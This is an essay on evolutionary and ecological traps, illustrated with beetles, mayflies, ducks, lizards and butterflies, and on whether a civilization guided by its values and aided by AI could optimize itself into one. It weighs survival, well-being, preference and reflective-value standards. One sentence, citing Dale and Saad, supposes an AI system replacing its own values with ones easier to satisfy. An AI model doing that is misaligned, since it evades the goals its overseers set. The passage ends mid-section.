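# Can a civilization guided by its own values optimize itself into a trap?

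## What evolutionary traps are

An evolutionary trap is a case where rapid change makes animals prefer, or fail to avoid, an option that lowers their fitness (their success in surviving and reproducing) although a better one is available. Conservation biologists use this term from behavioral ecology to explain why some animals seek out foods, mates or nesting places that harm them. The question here is whether a civilization that pursues its own preferences, with help from artificial intelligence (AI), could also end up badly off, with no way back. The answer depends on the conditions that define an evolutionary trap, which are stricter than the everyday word "trap" suggests.

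### The beetle and the bottle

The best-known case is an Australian jewel beetle, a glossy golden-brown insect about four centimeters long. The males fly a meter or two above the ground in search of females, which are large and cannot fly. In September 1981, at Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, the squat brown kind that Australians call stubbies. Bec Crew describes the small test that followed in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. The two men set four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted males. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and they "did not leave unless displaced by us", according to the original report, quoted in WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). One male stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals, and a dead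 male covered with ants lay about an inch from the same bottle.

Gwynne and Rentz attributed the male beetles' attraction to the bottles' appearance. The glass is the color of the beetle, and the small bumps around the base of the bottle reflect light much as the bumps on the beetle's wing cases do. The males ignored bottles of other shades. They also ignored bottles that still held beer, so the beer was not what attracted them.

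A cue is a perceivable feature that an organism uses to judge an option whose real worth it cannot see directly. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) lists size, red-brown color and bumpy texture as the cues by which a male of this species judges a mate. His preference is his readiness to choose one option when others are available. His fitness depends on whether the choice leads to offspring, and mating with a bottle produces none.

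The evidence for this case is weaker than its fame suggests. Robertson and Blumstein write that males mobbed the bottles while ignoring fertile females nearby, and that the trap ended when the manufacturer changed the design and the bumps disappeared. The 1983 report, in the passage that Crew quotes, warned only that bottles "could potentially" interfere with the beetle's mating. Four bottles on open ground can show that males find bottles attractive, but not that males choose them over females or how many fewer offspring the population has as a result. The beetle's name is also unsettled. Most accounts call it *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, but Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, split a second species off from it. They also report a colleague's observation that females perch in foliage and release pheromones, and that males fly to them. If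 that is right, males normally have a scent to follow as well, but the look of the glass attracted them without it.

### Why animals go by cues

A bird choosing a territory in spring cannot check whether the place will have enough insects to feed its chicks weeks later. It can see whether the leaves are fresh and green, and in most years green leaves and insects have occurred together. In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, Robertson and Hutto (2006) treat this as the root of ecological traps. An animal has to choose before the consequences exist, so it usually responds to features that are only indirectly linked to the benefits of its choice. Natural selection acts on the consequences. Birds that followed a rule leading them to good territories left more young, so the rule spread without any bird needing to know why it worked.

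Animals use only some features of the world as cues. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, a paper on animal learning, cites a model by Dunlap and Stephens in which an animal should follow a cue mainly when the cue has been reliable and the best action would be uncertain without it. Animals that evolved on islands without predators, for instance, often ignore signs of a predator, because their best behavior never depended on such signs. Noonan, in *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 2*, a university lecture, explains that evolved rules are only as complex as normal circumstances require, since a rule elaborate enough to cover every contingency could make an animal respond to noise. So when an animal follows a cue into harm, its simple rule is working as it evolved to, but the environment has changed.

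Two of Noonan's examples show how small a change can create an evolutionary trap. Great tits use day length to time their breeding so that the chicks hatch when prey is plentiful. Warmer springs have changed when the insects appear, but day length has not changed, so the chicks now hatch when food is short. American robins time their spring migration by air temperature. They now reach their summer grounds earlier, but the growing season there has not shifted, and the wait between their arrival and the first bare ground has grown by 18 days. Both species respond to their cues as accurately as ever, but those cues no longer match when food is available.

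Selection can in principle repair a rule like this, because individuals that respond less to the misleading cue leave more descendants. The repair takes generations, though, and street lighting, plastic and pesticides can spread faster than that. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, point out that a population may fall below a critical size, and go extinct, before it has adapted. The cue's good record makes matters worse. National Geographic (2013), reporting on a review by Robertson, Rehage and Sih, gives their prediction that a trap is more likely to work the more it resembles a cue that animals relied on in the past, above all if that cue was dependable. (The picture with the article is of a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light.)

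### How the term grew

The phrase "ecological trap" goes back to a study by Dwernychuk and Boag (1972), who spent three years following ducks that nested among gulls on islands in Miquelon Lake, Alberta. The gulls kept other egg-eating birds off the islands, and the two biologists estimated that more than 90% of the duck eggs would have hatched if their own trapping and handling of the ducks had not let the gulls steal some. But the ducklings died in greater proportion where there were more gulls, mostly in their first week, and their survival fell to zero as the gull colony neared 500 pairs. A duck that chose an island for the safety of her eggs could therefore lose the whole brood within days of hatching.

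Gates and Gysel took up the idea in 1978, and for the next two decades it remained an idea about habitat. Schlaepfer and colleagues widened it in 2002. They kept "ecological trap" for poor choices of habitat and coined "evolutionary trap" for the larger class of cases in which a decision about behavior or life history no longer leads to the outcome it once did. This class includes mistakes about food, mates and navigation. Sea turtles swallow clear plastic that looks like jellyfish. Male southern toads try to mate with females that cars have killed, because a motionless female is normally a receptive one. Turtle hatchlings find the sea at night by heading for the light of the open horizon, and lamps on the beachfront can draw them inland, where few survive.

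Some of these traps arise because the outcome of following an old cue has changed, as with the great tits, and others because a new object mimics the cue, as with the bottle and the plastic. Robertson and Hutto treat traps as a property of individual behavior, not of populations, which matters for any attempt to apply the idea to larger units. A population may shrink because its members are trapped or hold steady because few of them encounter the trap, but the trap is equally real in both cases.

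### Severe traps, equal-preference traps and undervalued resources

Robertson and Hutto compare two properties of a habitat: how attractive it is to the animal, and how suitable it is for survival and reproduction. Write *A* for attractiveness and *Q* for real quality. Two available options *X* and *Y* then form a trap when

*Q(X)* < *Q(Y)* and yet *A(X)* ≥ *A(Y)*.

In an equal-preference trap, the worse option is as attractive as the better one, so animals choose it just as readily. In a severe trap, the worse option is more attractive, so animals prefer it. A severe trap should do more damage to a population because it draws animals away from good habitat, whereas an equal-preference trap only fails to steer them toward it.

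A hypothetical animal that judges habitat by shrub density shows how each arises. Suppose land managers replant a poor, sparse site until its shrubs are as dense as those of a good site, without improving anything else. The animal can no longer tell the two apart, so the poor site is an equal-preference trap. If the managers plant more shrubs than any natural site has, the animal will prefer the poor site, and the trap is severe. A trap can also form when quality falls but attraction stays the same. A forest sprayed against insects may be as green as before, so a bird that eats insects but chooses habitat by greenness will settle there as readily as in unsprayed forest. If the spray also made the leaves glisten, the bird would prefer the sprayed forest, because attraction would have risen while quality fell.

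The overplanted site is an example of a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural thing it resembles. The bottle may be another: Robertson and Blumstein suggest that males mistook it for a large and fertile female. Supernormal stimuli are a common cause of severe traps, but they are not traps by themselves. If the extra shrubs also hid nests from predators well enough to make the site the best one available, the animals would benefit from being strongly drawn to it.

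Cues can also make a good option look bad, so that animals avoid it. Gilroy and Sutherland (2007), in *Beyond ecological traps*, drew attention to such options, called undervalued resources. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives high-quality restored habitats and unfamiliar foods as examples. An undervalued resource and a severe trap can satisfy the same inequality in the notation above, since in both the animal chooses the worse option over the better one. But in a trap a bad option looks good and the animal loses something it used to have, whereas an animal that avoids a new undervalued resource only misses a gain. Undervaluing a resource may be the harder error to notice, because an animal that stays away from a good site never has the experience that would correct it.

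### No better option, no trap

Both halves of the inequality matter, but people who borrow the idea tend to forget the half about *Y*. Robertson and Hutto require that animals in the preferred habitat do worse than they would have done in *other available habitats*. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (2016) likewise describes animals that prefer the most dangerous option "even when better options are available". An animal is not in a trap just because it does badly, or does worse than its ancestors did. If the managers in the spraying example treat the entire forest, a bird that settles there will raise few chicks, but it has made no mistake. Sharper senses or a better rule would not help it, because it has nowhere better to settle.

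The same goes for an animal that others have pushed out. Dominant individuals sometimes hold the good territories, so weaker ones crowd into poor ground. This is why Robertson and Hutto don't treat crowding as a sign of preference. An animal's failure to settle in a better valley also isn't evidence of what it prefers if the valley is beyond the range of its senses.

An island in Miquelon Lake is a trap for a nesting duck only if she would have raised more young somewhere else within reach. When an island had 500 pairs of gulls and no ducklings survived, almost any other nesting place would have been better. With fewer gulls, the answer is less obvious, because the duck's eggs are safer on the island but she loses some of her ducklings.

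### Mismatches and social traps

Writers who apply this kind of reasoning to people more often speak of evolutionary mismatch. ProSocial World (2024) defines mismatch as a disequilibrium between an organism and its environment, in which a trait that evolved in one setting does new harm in a later one. On this account, traps are a subtype of mismatch. Mismatch also covers traits that involve no choice, such as a hare's coat turning white for a winter without snow, whereas a trap requires the chooser to pass over a better option. Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, bring the two vocabularies together by asking when an animal in a novel situation will wrongly approach, avoid or ignore what it meets. The human appetite for sugar and fat appears in both literatures, and *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*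 calls it an evolutionary trap. Because a trap requires a better option, that label fits someone who passes over better food within reach. For someone who can get nothing else, the appetite may still be a mismatch, but it is not a trap.

People also use "trap" for arms races and overfishing, where every party sees the harm but none can stop it alone. The male beetle is in a different kind of trap, because his cues mislead him about the bottle. A fishing crew may know exactly what is happening to the stock and still be right that staying in port would only leave the fish to others. Because no single crew has a better option, none is in an evolutionary trap, although the crews together could do better by agreeing to fish less. Better information would free the beetle but do little for a crew, which needs an agreement that binds the others.

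The distinction between evolutionary traps and social traps is not always clear. *Social traps and environmental policy* (1987), an article in the journal *BioScience*, uses "social trap" for situations in which misleading short-term incentives serve as the bait. An incentive that misleads people about the long run acts partly like the false cue in an evolutionary trap. A society could have both problems at once, but they would need different remedies, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

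### What the idea needs before it fits a civilization

Applying the biological account to a civilization requires identifying four things. The first is a cue, a feature that the society uses to judge its options and that used to go along with what it really wanted. The second is a standard that plays the role of fitness, because without one there is no sense in which the society has chosen badly. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, use wellbeing, which includes survival and reproduction, but other standards are possible. The third is a better course that the society could actually have taken. The fourth is a reason the mistake isn't corrected, since people can notice a mistake and argue about it within a single lifetime, while the beetle has to wait for natural selection.

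## By what standard a civilization could be trapped

Biologists judge the male beetle on the bottle by his fitness, and by that standard he has chosen badly. People are harder to judge this way because they do not aim at fitness. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) points out that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs whenever they could. Few do, because most people have no "great desire for reproductive success abstractly conceived". They want sex, love, children they can raise well, and many things unrelated to children. Couples in rich countries often choose to have far fewer children than they could support.

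Suppose the people of a civilization live long, do work they enjoy and have one or two children per couple, so that each generation is smaller than the last. Their birth rate fell because they got several things they valued. An ecologist who saw the same decline in a bird population might look for a trap, but these people have not mistaken one thing for another. Anyone who calls the decline a failure has to explain why people should care how many descendants they have when they don't. Greater fitness is not a good enough reason. Bostrom writes that if a plague killed all the mammals, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but the outcome would still not be good.

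Given this objection, a falling birth rate does not by itself show that people are trapped as the beetles are. Showing that a civilization is trapped requires either another standard or a separate argument that survival matters.

### The dispute over human evolution

AI researchers disagree about whether people have departed from what evolution selected for. They care because human evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence, so it may be evidence of what happens when engineers train an AI toward a goal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), argued that selection favored apes for their inclusive genetic fitness (the success of their genes, counting copies in relatives). He argued that it nevertheless produced people who pursue food and sex for their own sake, and who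 invented condoms when they became clever enough to reason about fitness directly.

Jacob Cannell replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are an enormous success by any reasonable count. He scores humans above 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence often drew species away from reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier species that became too intelligent to reproduce, and we don't. This is weak evidence, because the missing ruins fit equally well with the simpler possibility that no earlier species on Earth became that intelligent.

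The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre objected that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, regardless of the total population. Suppose a gene's carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbors, but each copy of the gene slightly lowers the reproduction of the whole species. The gene will spread to every member, even if the species then dies out. Measured by relative frequency, people who could easily raise more children but choose not to are failing, even if there are billions of them.

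Kaj Sotala took a third position in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He imagines breeding a hundred moths for pale color. In one generation the gene variant for paleness has a fitness of 45 and the variant for darkness 32.5, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeding favored it. On this view, selection gave humans a set of traits, including desires for sex, for children and for looking after children, and contraception disabled none of them, since people still act on them all. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset, and people limited their numbers by infanticide or neglect long before modern contraceptives. A low birth rate in a rich country could likewise come from people weighing the burdens and benefits of having children.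 But circumstances have changed, since Bostrom notes that welfare programs would now keep alive any number of children that a couple could not support.

So the verdict depends on whether one counts people, gene frequencies or traits, and biology doesn't determine which of these a civilization should care about. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had come to doubt that evolution has a goal, since it doesn't plan ahead. If it has none, people cannot have failed to meet it, and the standard for judging a civilization has to come from what people have reason to want.

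### Survival and well-being

People can value survival without having a duty to their genes to survive. If a civilization is judged by whether it survives and spreads, a trap is a course that its people prefer even though it shrinks or ends their civilization, when they could have taken one that did not. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on which values to give AI, treats survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a softer one because extinction is permanent. Survival and spread work better as a minimum than as the whole standard, because a civilization could last and spread while everyone in it was miserable.

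The writer Ronald Wright's "progress trap" is mainly about survival. *Fermi and Lotka* (Peacock, 2018) describes it as a species overcoming one threat with an innovation whose unintended side effects become the next threat, and gives dependence on fossil fuels as an example. This kind of trap can occur without a false cue. Coal may have been the best fuel available to the people who first burned it in quantity, in which case they were not in an evolutionary trap when they chose it. Their descendants may be in one if they still prefer coal when a better option is available.

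Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues at the Stockholm Resilience Centre chose human well-being as the standard for their mapping of global traps. This includes objective measures, such as access to sanitation and healthcare, and subjective ones, such as how content people are and how able they feel to fulfill their goals in life. For whole societies, they add what well-being depends on, including working institutions, infrastructure and a stable climate. They define a trap as a practice that began by helping people, now harms their well-being on a global scale or may come to, and has become hard to leave. They call their choice of standard pragmatic and do not try to settle how to define fitness for a species that can set its own goals.

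People with very different purposes can share well-being as a standard, and statisticians already collect much of the data. But people may feel content while their health declines, and then someone has to decide which counts for more. Well-being per person also need not fall when the population does, so the shrinking civilization imagined above might score very well on this standard.

### Present preferences

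Another answer is that a civilization does well to the extent that its members get what they now want. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe human preferences as the usual answer to what AI systems should serve. This answer is appealing partly because social scientists know how to measure preferences and engineers can train models to infer them. Dale and Saad point out that neither fact makes the answer correct. They think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

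If present preferences are the whole standard, traps become much rarer. In the notation used earlier for animals, *X* was a trap when it was at least as attractive as *Y*, *A(X)* ≥ *A(Y)*, but had lower real quality, *Q(X)* < *Q(Y)*. If quality means only how well an option satisfies the chooser's present preferences, then someone who knows what both options will bring and finds *X* at least as attractive must also rate it at least as good. So *Q(X)* ≥ *Q(Y)*, and *X* is not a trap, even if choosing it looks self-destructive to others.

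The result assumes that the chooser knows what the options will bring and that the preferences stay the same. Without the first assumption, people can misjudge what will satisfy them. A man who wants friends may settle for a television series about friends and stay lonely. If preferences change, a choice can prevent people from getting what they later want. A couple who put their careers before children at thirty may want, at fifty, the children they can no longer have. They were not mistaken about what they wanted at thirty, so whether they fell into a trap depends on whether their wishes at fifty count. A strict present-preference standard gives those wishes no weight until the couple have them.

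Preferences can also change in a way that hides a failure. Dale and Saad worry about an AI system that would rather replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy. A civilization could do something similar by raising its children to want whatever it could easily supply, and it would then be a great success by those children's preferences. Bostrom suggests that people who alter their own minds make a "safety pact", authorizing someone they trust to undo any change they would not have approved of beforehand. Under the pact, earlier preferences can override later ones. In the case of the couple, most people would probably sympathize more with the later preference, and the preference standard alone doesn't determine which should take priority.

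Bostrom also describes a case where people's wishes go unfulfilled although nobody misjudges anything. A million people want beings who enjoy life to exist in the distant future. Each sees that one person's money makes almost no difference and spends it on something else, so the beings disappear, though everyone would have been happier with a common fund. Like the fishing crews, these people are in a social trap, because none of them can do better by acting alone.

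### Reflective values

People do not always stand by their own preferences. Some addicts, for example, seek help to get rid of theirs. Reflective values are what people would want after adequate information, experience and thought. By this standard, a trap is a course that people choose now but would reject on reflection, when one they would endorse is open to them. This comes closest to the structure of the animal case because the standard is separate from the choice, although it still comes from the choosers. A present preference plays the part of the cue, since it is usually a fair guide to what someone would want on reflection but can differ from it.

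The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). An AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and would then act on the wishes that converged across humanity. *Grounding Value Learning* objects that it is hard to be sure the process would converge, or converge on a single answer. It proposes using the values that humans evolved to have instead, since scientists can at least study those. But people evolved to love sugar and fat, and the result is diabetes and heart attacks. An AI could serve that appetite as it is, serve the appetite people would have if they had fully adapted to their present surroundings, or develop better weight-loss drugs. Evolutionary psychology does not determine which of these it should do, so the essay returns to reflection. It notes that societies already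 do something similar, letting people do as they like when little is at stake and using warning labels and social pressure when more is. Most people like sugar but don't want to die of it, so they want societies to do this.

One commenter on the essay objected that human values conflict with each other, and that the evolved ones include a taste for dominance and a preference for one's own tribe. Reflection may not remove these conflicts, so two people could think for as long as they liked and still disagree about whether their society had gone wrong. In practice, nobody has observed what a whole civilization would want after adequate thought, either. The nearest evidence is what people choose after they have tried both alternatives, or have learned what they will lose by continuing on their current course.

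### Two opposite failures

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had met any aliens, given a galaxy of 100 billion stars that an expanding species could settle in a few million years. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) answered that the aliens "just get addicted to computer games". People, like other animals, follow cues of fitness. Technology can improve the real outcome, but it is better at supplying the cues alone, which Miller calls "fake fitness". Soda costs less than fresh juice, and filming a space adventure is easier than colonizing space. He argues that because the fakes improve faster than minds evolve resistance to them, most intelligent species put more and more into their pleasures and less into their children, and gradually die out.

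Miller's evidence is thin. He contrasts the inventions of 1900, such as cars, airplanes and zippers, with the companies that received the most patents in 2005, such as IBM, Canon and Sony, and concludes that invention has moved to virtual entertainment. But a memory chip can go into a hospital scanner as easily as into a game console. He also qualifies his prediction of extinction. Some people resist the temptation, partly for heritable reasons, and have more children, and Miller expects their descendants to take over. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, fit this description. Bostrom cites a 1953 study in which the average Hutterite woman had nine children. If such groups take over, the species survives, and the absence of any sign of aliens still needs explaining. A commenter on Cannell's essay doubts that they will, arguing that cultural influence lowers birth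 rates faster than selection can raise them and that no community has been immune. Whatever happens to the resisters, they show that the others had a better option by the standard of survival. Miller's aliens must have had such an option to count as trapped rather than unlucky.

In Bostrom's scenario, the fittest forms spread and everything worth valuing disappears. It begins with uploading, a hypothetical technology for scanning a brain and running the mind as software. Uploaded people copy themselves and compete for work. They stop doing arithmetic themselves because they can buy time on an arithmetic module. Later they outsource language, and finally they let an executive module read their goals and manage their assets. More efficient rivals outcompete those who keep doing these things for themselves. The result may be a rich and intricate economy with no conscious beings. In a milder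 version, the workers stay conscious but spend their lives improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, but he does not predict either outcome. Play, humor and art helped our ancestors reproduce, and nothing guarantees that they will help anyone in the future. They might survive as displays, as the peacock's tail does, because a display that is hard to produce is a reliable sign of hidden qualities. Bostrom doubts they will, because many displays serve sexual selection, and uploaded minds can reproduce by copying themselves. An auditor could also certify the same qualities using fewer resources. And some displays are simply wasteful, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

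The two stories come out differently under the four standards:

| Standard | Miller's game players | Bostrom's outsourcers |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and spread | Failure: the species dies out | Success, if the modules count as descendants |
| Human well-being | Contentment for the living, with fewer of them each generation | Failure: nobody remains to be well |
| Present preferences | Success, if simulated lives are what they want | Failure for anyone who wanted conscious life to go on |
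| Reflective values | Failure, if they would have chosen otherwise after thought | Failure, in Bostrom's judgment |

The last row is conditional because a species that understood what it was giving up, thought it through and still chose a contented ending would have made no mistake by its reflective values. Miller assumes his aliens never thought about it.

The outsourcers also go wrong for a different reason from the game players. They are largely in a social trap, because they may see exactly what is happening and still have to outsource or lose their livelihood. Bostrom therefore proposes coordination through a single worldwide authority that could tax outsourcing, though he warns that such an authority might also make an oppressive regime permanent. But a false cue could also contribute. If the modules behave much as the people did, a society that judges minds by their behavior would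 not notice when the last conscious mind was gone.

### Can evolved values judge themselves?

Reflection has to start from the values people already have, which natural selection helped to shape. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that selection favored whatever values helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct, so we have no justification for trusting them. If that is right, careful thought might only carry people further into an old error. Dale and Saad explain the reasoning with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone once gave her a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any justification for it. Sharon Street applies the argument to all our normative values, while others apply it only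 to particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

If the debunking argument succeeds against all values, it undermines every standard discussed here, since calling survival or well-being good is a value judgment. But it would not show that people are in an evolutionary trap. In an evolutionary trap, a cue that once worked stops working because the environment changes, as the beetle's cue did when bottles appeared. According to the debunking argument, our values never tracked moral truth, so there was no earlier time when following them worked.

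Some philosophers object that the same reasoning would discredit beliefs that nobody wants to give up. Dale and Saad consider the sweeping versions of the argument the least plausible, since an argument that would overturn most of what a person believes may itself deserve doubt. Other philosophers look for a third factor that explains both why we hold a value and why it is right. If survival is good, then creatures selected to value survival will be roughly right about it, even if selection does not depend on moral truth. But this reply assumes that survival is good, which is the kind of judgment in dispute.

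Street's answer is constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a suitable procedure of reflection would yield from the attitudes people actually have. On this view, different things would have been right if humans had evolved differently. Constructivism suits a standard of reflective values because it recognizes no moral truth apart from what such reflection would yield. It still doesn't protect every value. Dale and Saad give the example of the belief that wasting food is always wrong. If a person who fully understood why humans evolved to feel this way would drop the belief, then it is mistaken by the constructivist's own test. The narrower debunking arguments can therefore become part of reflection, since a well-informed person would know where a value came from.

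Dale and Saad leave the debate open and ask what to do in the meantime. For powerful AI systems, they argue, it is better to err on the side of changing values too little in response to such arguments, because a wrong response could make almost any safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, for whom most mistakes are acceptable if they are eventually overcome, but adopting goals that would destroy the future is not. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. They accept that this makes sense only where waiting is safer than acting, which rules out combat and highway driving.

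## Experiments and field studies on trapped animals

Biologists who study traps in animals can set aside the debate over standards because they judge a choice by its effect on survival and reproduction, which they can often measure. To prove that a trap exists, they have to measure both parts of its definition: how readily the animals take each option, and whether those that take the suspected trap survive less well or leave fewer young than the rest. Robertson and Blumstein use this as their test.

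Identifying a trap requires evidence of both which habitat animals prefer and how well they breed there. Red-necked grebes settle at commercial fish ponds because the ponds are full of food, but the fish in a pond are all the same age and too large to feed to chicks, so the broods fail. A biologist who recorded only where the grebes settled would mistake the ponds for excellent habitat. Counting failed broods would not prove a trap either, unless the parents had passed over a better place to breed.

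*Forbidden fruit*, a study of grizzly bears in an area with plentiful berries and many people, estimated how attractive each place was to the bears from models of where their foods occur. The researchers then tracked what happened to the bears using records of bear deaths and eight years of DNA samples, which identify individual animals. They concluded that abundant fruit and human settlement together had created a trap.

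Biologists also have to work out which cue the animals are following, and it may be one that people can't perceive.

### Mayflies on a dry road

Light normally vibrates in every direction at right angles to its path. When it bounces off a smooth, dark, level surface such as a lake, much of the reflected light is horizontally polarized, meaning that it vibrates horizontally. People notice only the glare, but many water insects can detect the polarization and use it to find water.

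Mayflies grow up in water and live only briefly as adults, when they mate and lay their eggs on the surface of a stream or lake. Near a mountain creek outside Budapest, they also mated over a dry asphalt road and laid their eggs on it, year after year. Some entomologists had suggested that mayflies use roads as landmarks for gathering, but mayflies don't normally lay eggs on landmarks. Others had suggested that wet roads shine like water, but this road was dry. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) tested whether polarized light was the reason.

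The researchers spread sheets of plastic, cloth and foil on the road at dusk, rearranged them at random, and counted the mayflies that landed on a patch ten centimeters square in thirty seconds. All the materials were black, white or gray, so color could not affect the choice. On May 23, 1996, they made fourteen such counts of one species. In total, 530 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminum foil. At the peak of the swarm, 166 landed on the black patch in one count, and the researchers could hear them strike the sheet like raindrops.

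| Test surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarization | Mayflies landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | Very many |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | A few |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | Almost none |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | Almost none |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | Almost none |
| Aluminum foil | 100 | 3% | Almost none |

The dry road had a brightness of 26 and a degree of polarization of 31%, which rose to 51% when the asphalt was wet.

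The comparison between the black plastic and the matt black cloth is the most informative, because the two are about equally dark and only the plastic polarizes light strongly. Mayflies drawn to dark surfaces would have landed on both, and if they were drawn to bright ones, they would have chosen the foil. The surfaces did not differ in temperature, and the black and white plastics, both polyethylene, should have smelled the same. The slightly shiny cloth was an accidental extra test, because it polarized light a little. It attracted 38 mayflies over ten counts, compared with 217 on the black plastic and 3 on the white cloth.

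Kriska and colleagues also lifted the black plastic sheet and carried it slowly along, keeping it level, and the swarm followed. When they held it upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarized, the mayflies ignored it. Mayflies that they netted over the plastic and released over other materials flew back to the plastic. After the evening's mating had ended, though, the mayflies rested on all the surfaces alike, so the preference for polarized light applied only when they were looking for somewhere to breed.

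This is unusually good evidence about the cue. The evidence about fitness is simpler, since a female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs and any she lays on asphalt die. But the counts don't show what share of the females laid on the road, so we can't tell from them how much the creek's population lost. They also compare artificial surfaces only with one another, not with the creek. The road may well have been more attractive than the creek, since ripples, stones and shade broke up the creek's reflection, while light from the asphalt was evenly and horizontally polarized. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, write that water insects prefer asphalt, dark glass and solar panels to nearby rivers and lakes, which would make these surfaces severe traps.

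Horváth, Kriska, Robertson and colleagues tested solar panels in 2010 and found that mayflies, stoneflies and some other flies tried to breed on them. Panels divided by a white grid, which breaks up the polarized reflection, attracted 10 to 26 times fewer insects, so the polarization was again responsible. The researchers measured how attractive the panels were but, as the environmental news site Enviweb pointed out, not how they affected reproduction. They therefore did not test the warning in a university announcement, *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects* (2010), that local populations could collapse.

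A trap can also combine cues that an animal uses for different purposes. Insects that fly at night steer by the moon, and street lamps draw them off course. In a parking lot, the lamp provides one cue and the polarizing asphalt another. Robertson and colleagues report that water insects prefer to lay eggs on artificial surfaces with a lamp above them, and that the lamp seems to matter more than the polarization. They suggest that insects did not evolve a way to keep the two cues apart because the cues almost never occurred together in the past.

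### How many traps biologists have confirmed

Robertson and Blumstein searched the scientific literature for the terms "ecological trap" and "evolutionary trap", and for papers that cited, or were cited by, three central works. Of the 594 papers they found, only 43 had evidence of both preference and an effect on survival or reproduction in animals whose conservation status the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed. Those 43 papers covered 100 species. Robertson and Blumstein also cite a 2016 review by Robin Hale and Stephen Swearer for the spread of traps across the major animal groups.

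A search of this kind also picks up theory, computer models and studies that measured only preference or only fitness, so the drop from 594 to 43 does not mean that biologists looked for a trap in the other 551 and found none. The survey also cannot show how common traps are in nature, because researchers who use the term tend to work where they already suspect one.

Of the 100 species, 53% were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of all birds, 20% of mammals, 35% of a selected set of reptiles and 41% of amphibians. Traps might be pushing these species toward extinction. But biologists spend much of their time on rare animals, so they may just be finding more of the traps that affect them. Robertson and Blumstein raise this possibility and do not claim to have ruled it out.

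In their earlier article, Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing used data from 27 papers to estimate how much traps harm the animals in them. On average, trapped animals did worse in survival or reproduction by 1.3 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.7. That is a large effect, but the estimate included only papers that had demonstrated a trap. The harm was greatest where people had made a poor option more attractive, and smaller where they had made an attractive option worse. Severe traps also looked more harmful than equal-preference traps, as theory predicts. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing treat this prediction as supported, but the support is weak because the two confidence intervals overlap.

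Most of these studies lasted only a few seasons, so it is hard to link a trap to the long decline of a population. Robertson and Blumstein name two populations that traps destroyed. One was a population of the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard of the Negev Desert, a species that was already critically endangered. A restoration project planted trees where none had grown before, and shrikes hunted the lizards from them. The lizards choose their habitat by other features, so they kept settling there as readily as before, and one of the species' last two populations disappeared. According to Robertson and colleagues, restoration projects are the third most common human cause of accidental traps, because a change that helps one species can expose another.

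The other population was a butterfly's, and two biologists watched it for most of the time it took to disappear.

### The butterflies of Schneider's Meadow

Edith's checkerspot is a butterfly of western North America. One isolated population lived around the edges of Schneider's Meadow, a spring-fed cattle pasture in Carson City, Nevada. Its caterpillars traditionally fed on blue-eyed Mary (*Collinsia parviflora*), a tiny native annual that withers in early summer. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes what happened when the butterflies switched to a better plant.

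The butterflies had always faced a trade-off on *Collinsia*. A female caterpillar that feeds longer in spring becomes a butterfly with more eggs, but she lays them later, and more of her young starve when the plants dry up. Selection had favored late laying, so many caterpillars starved every year.

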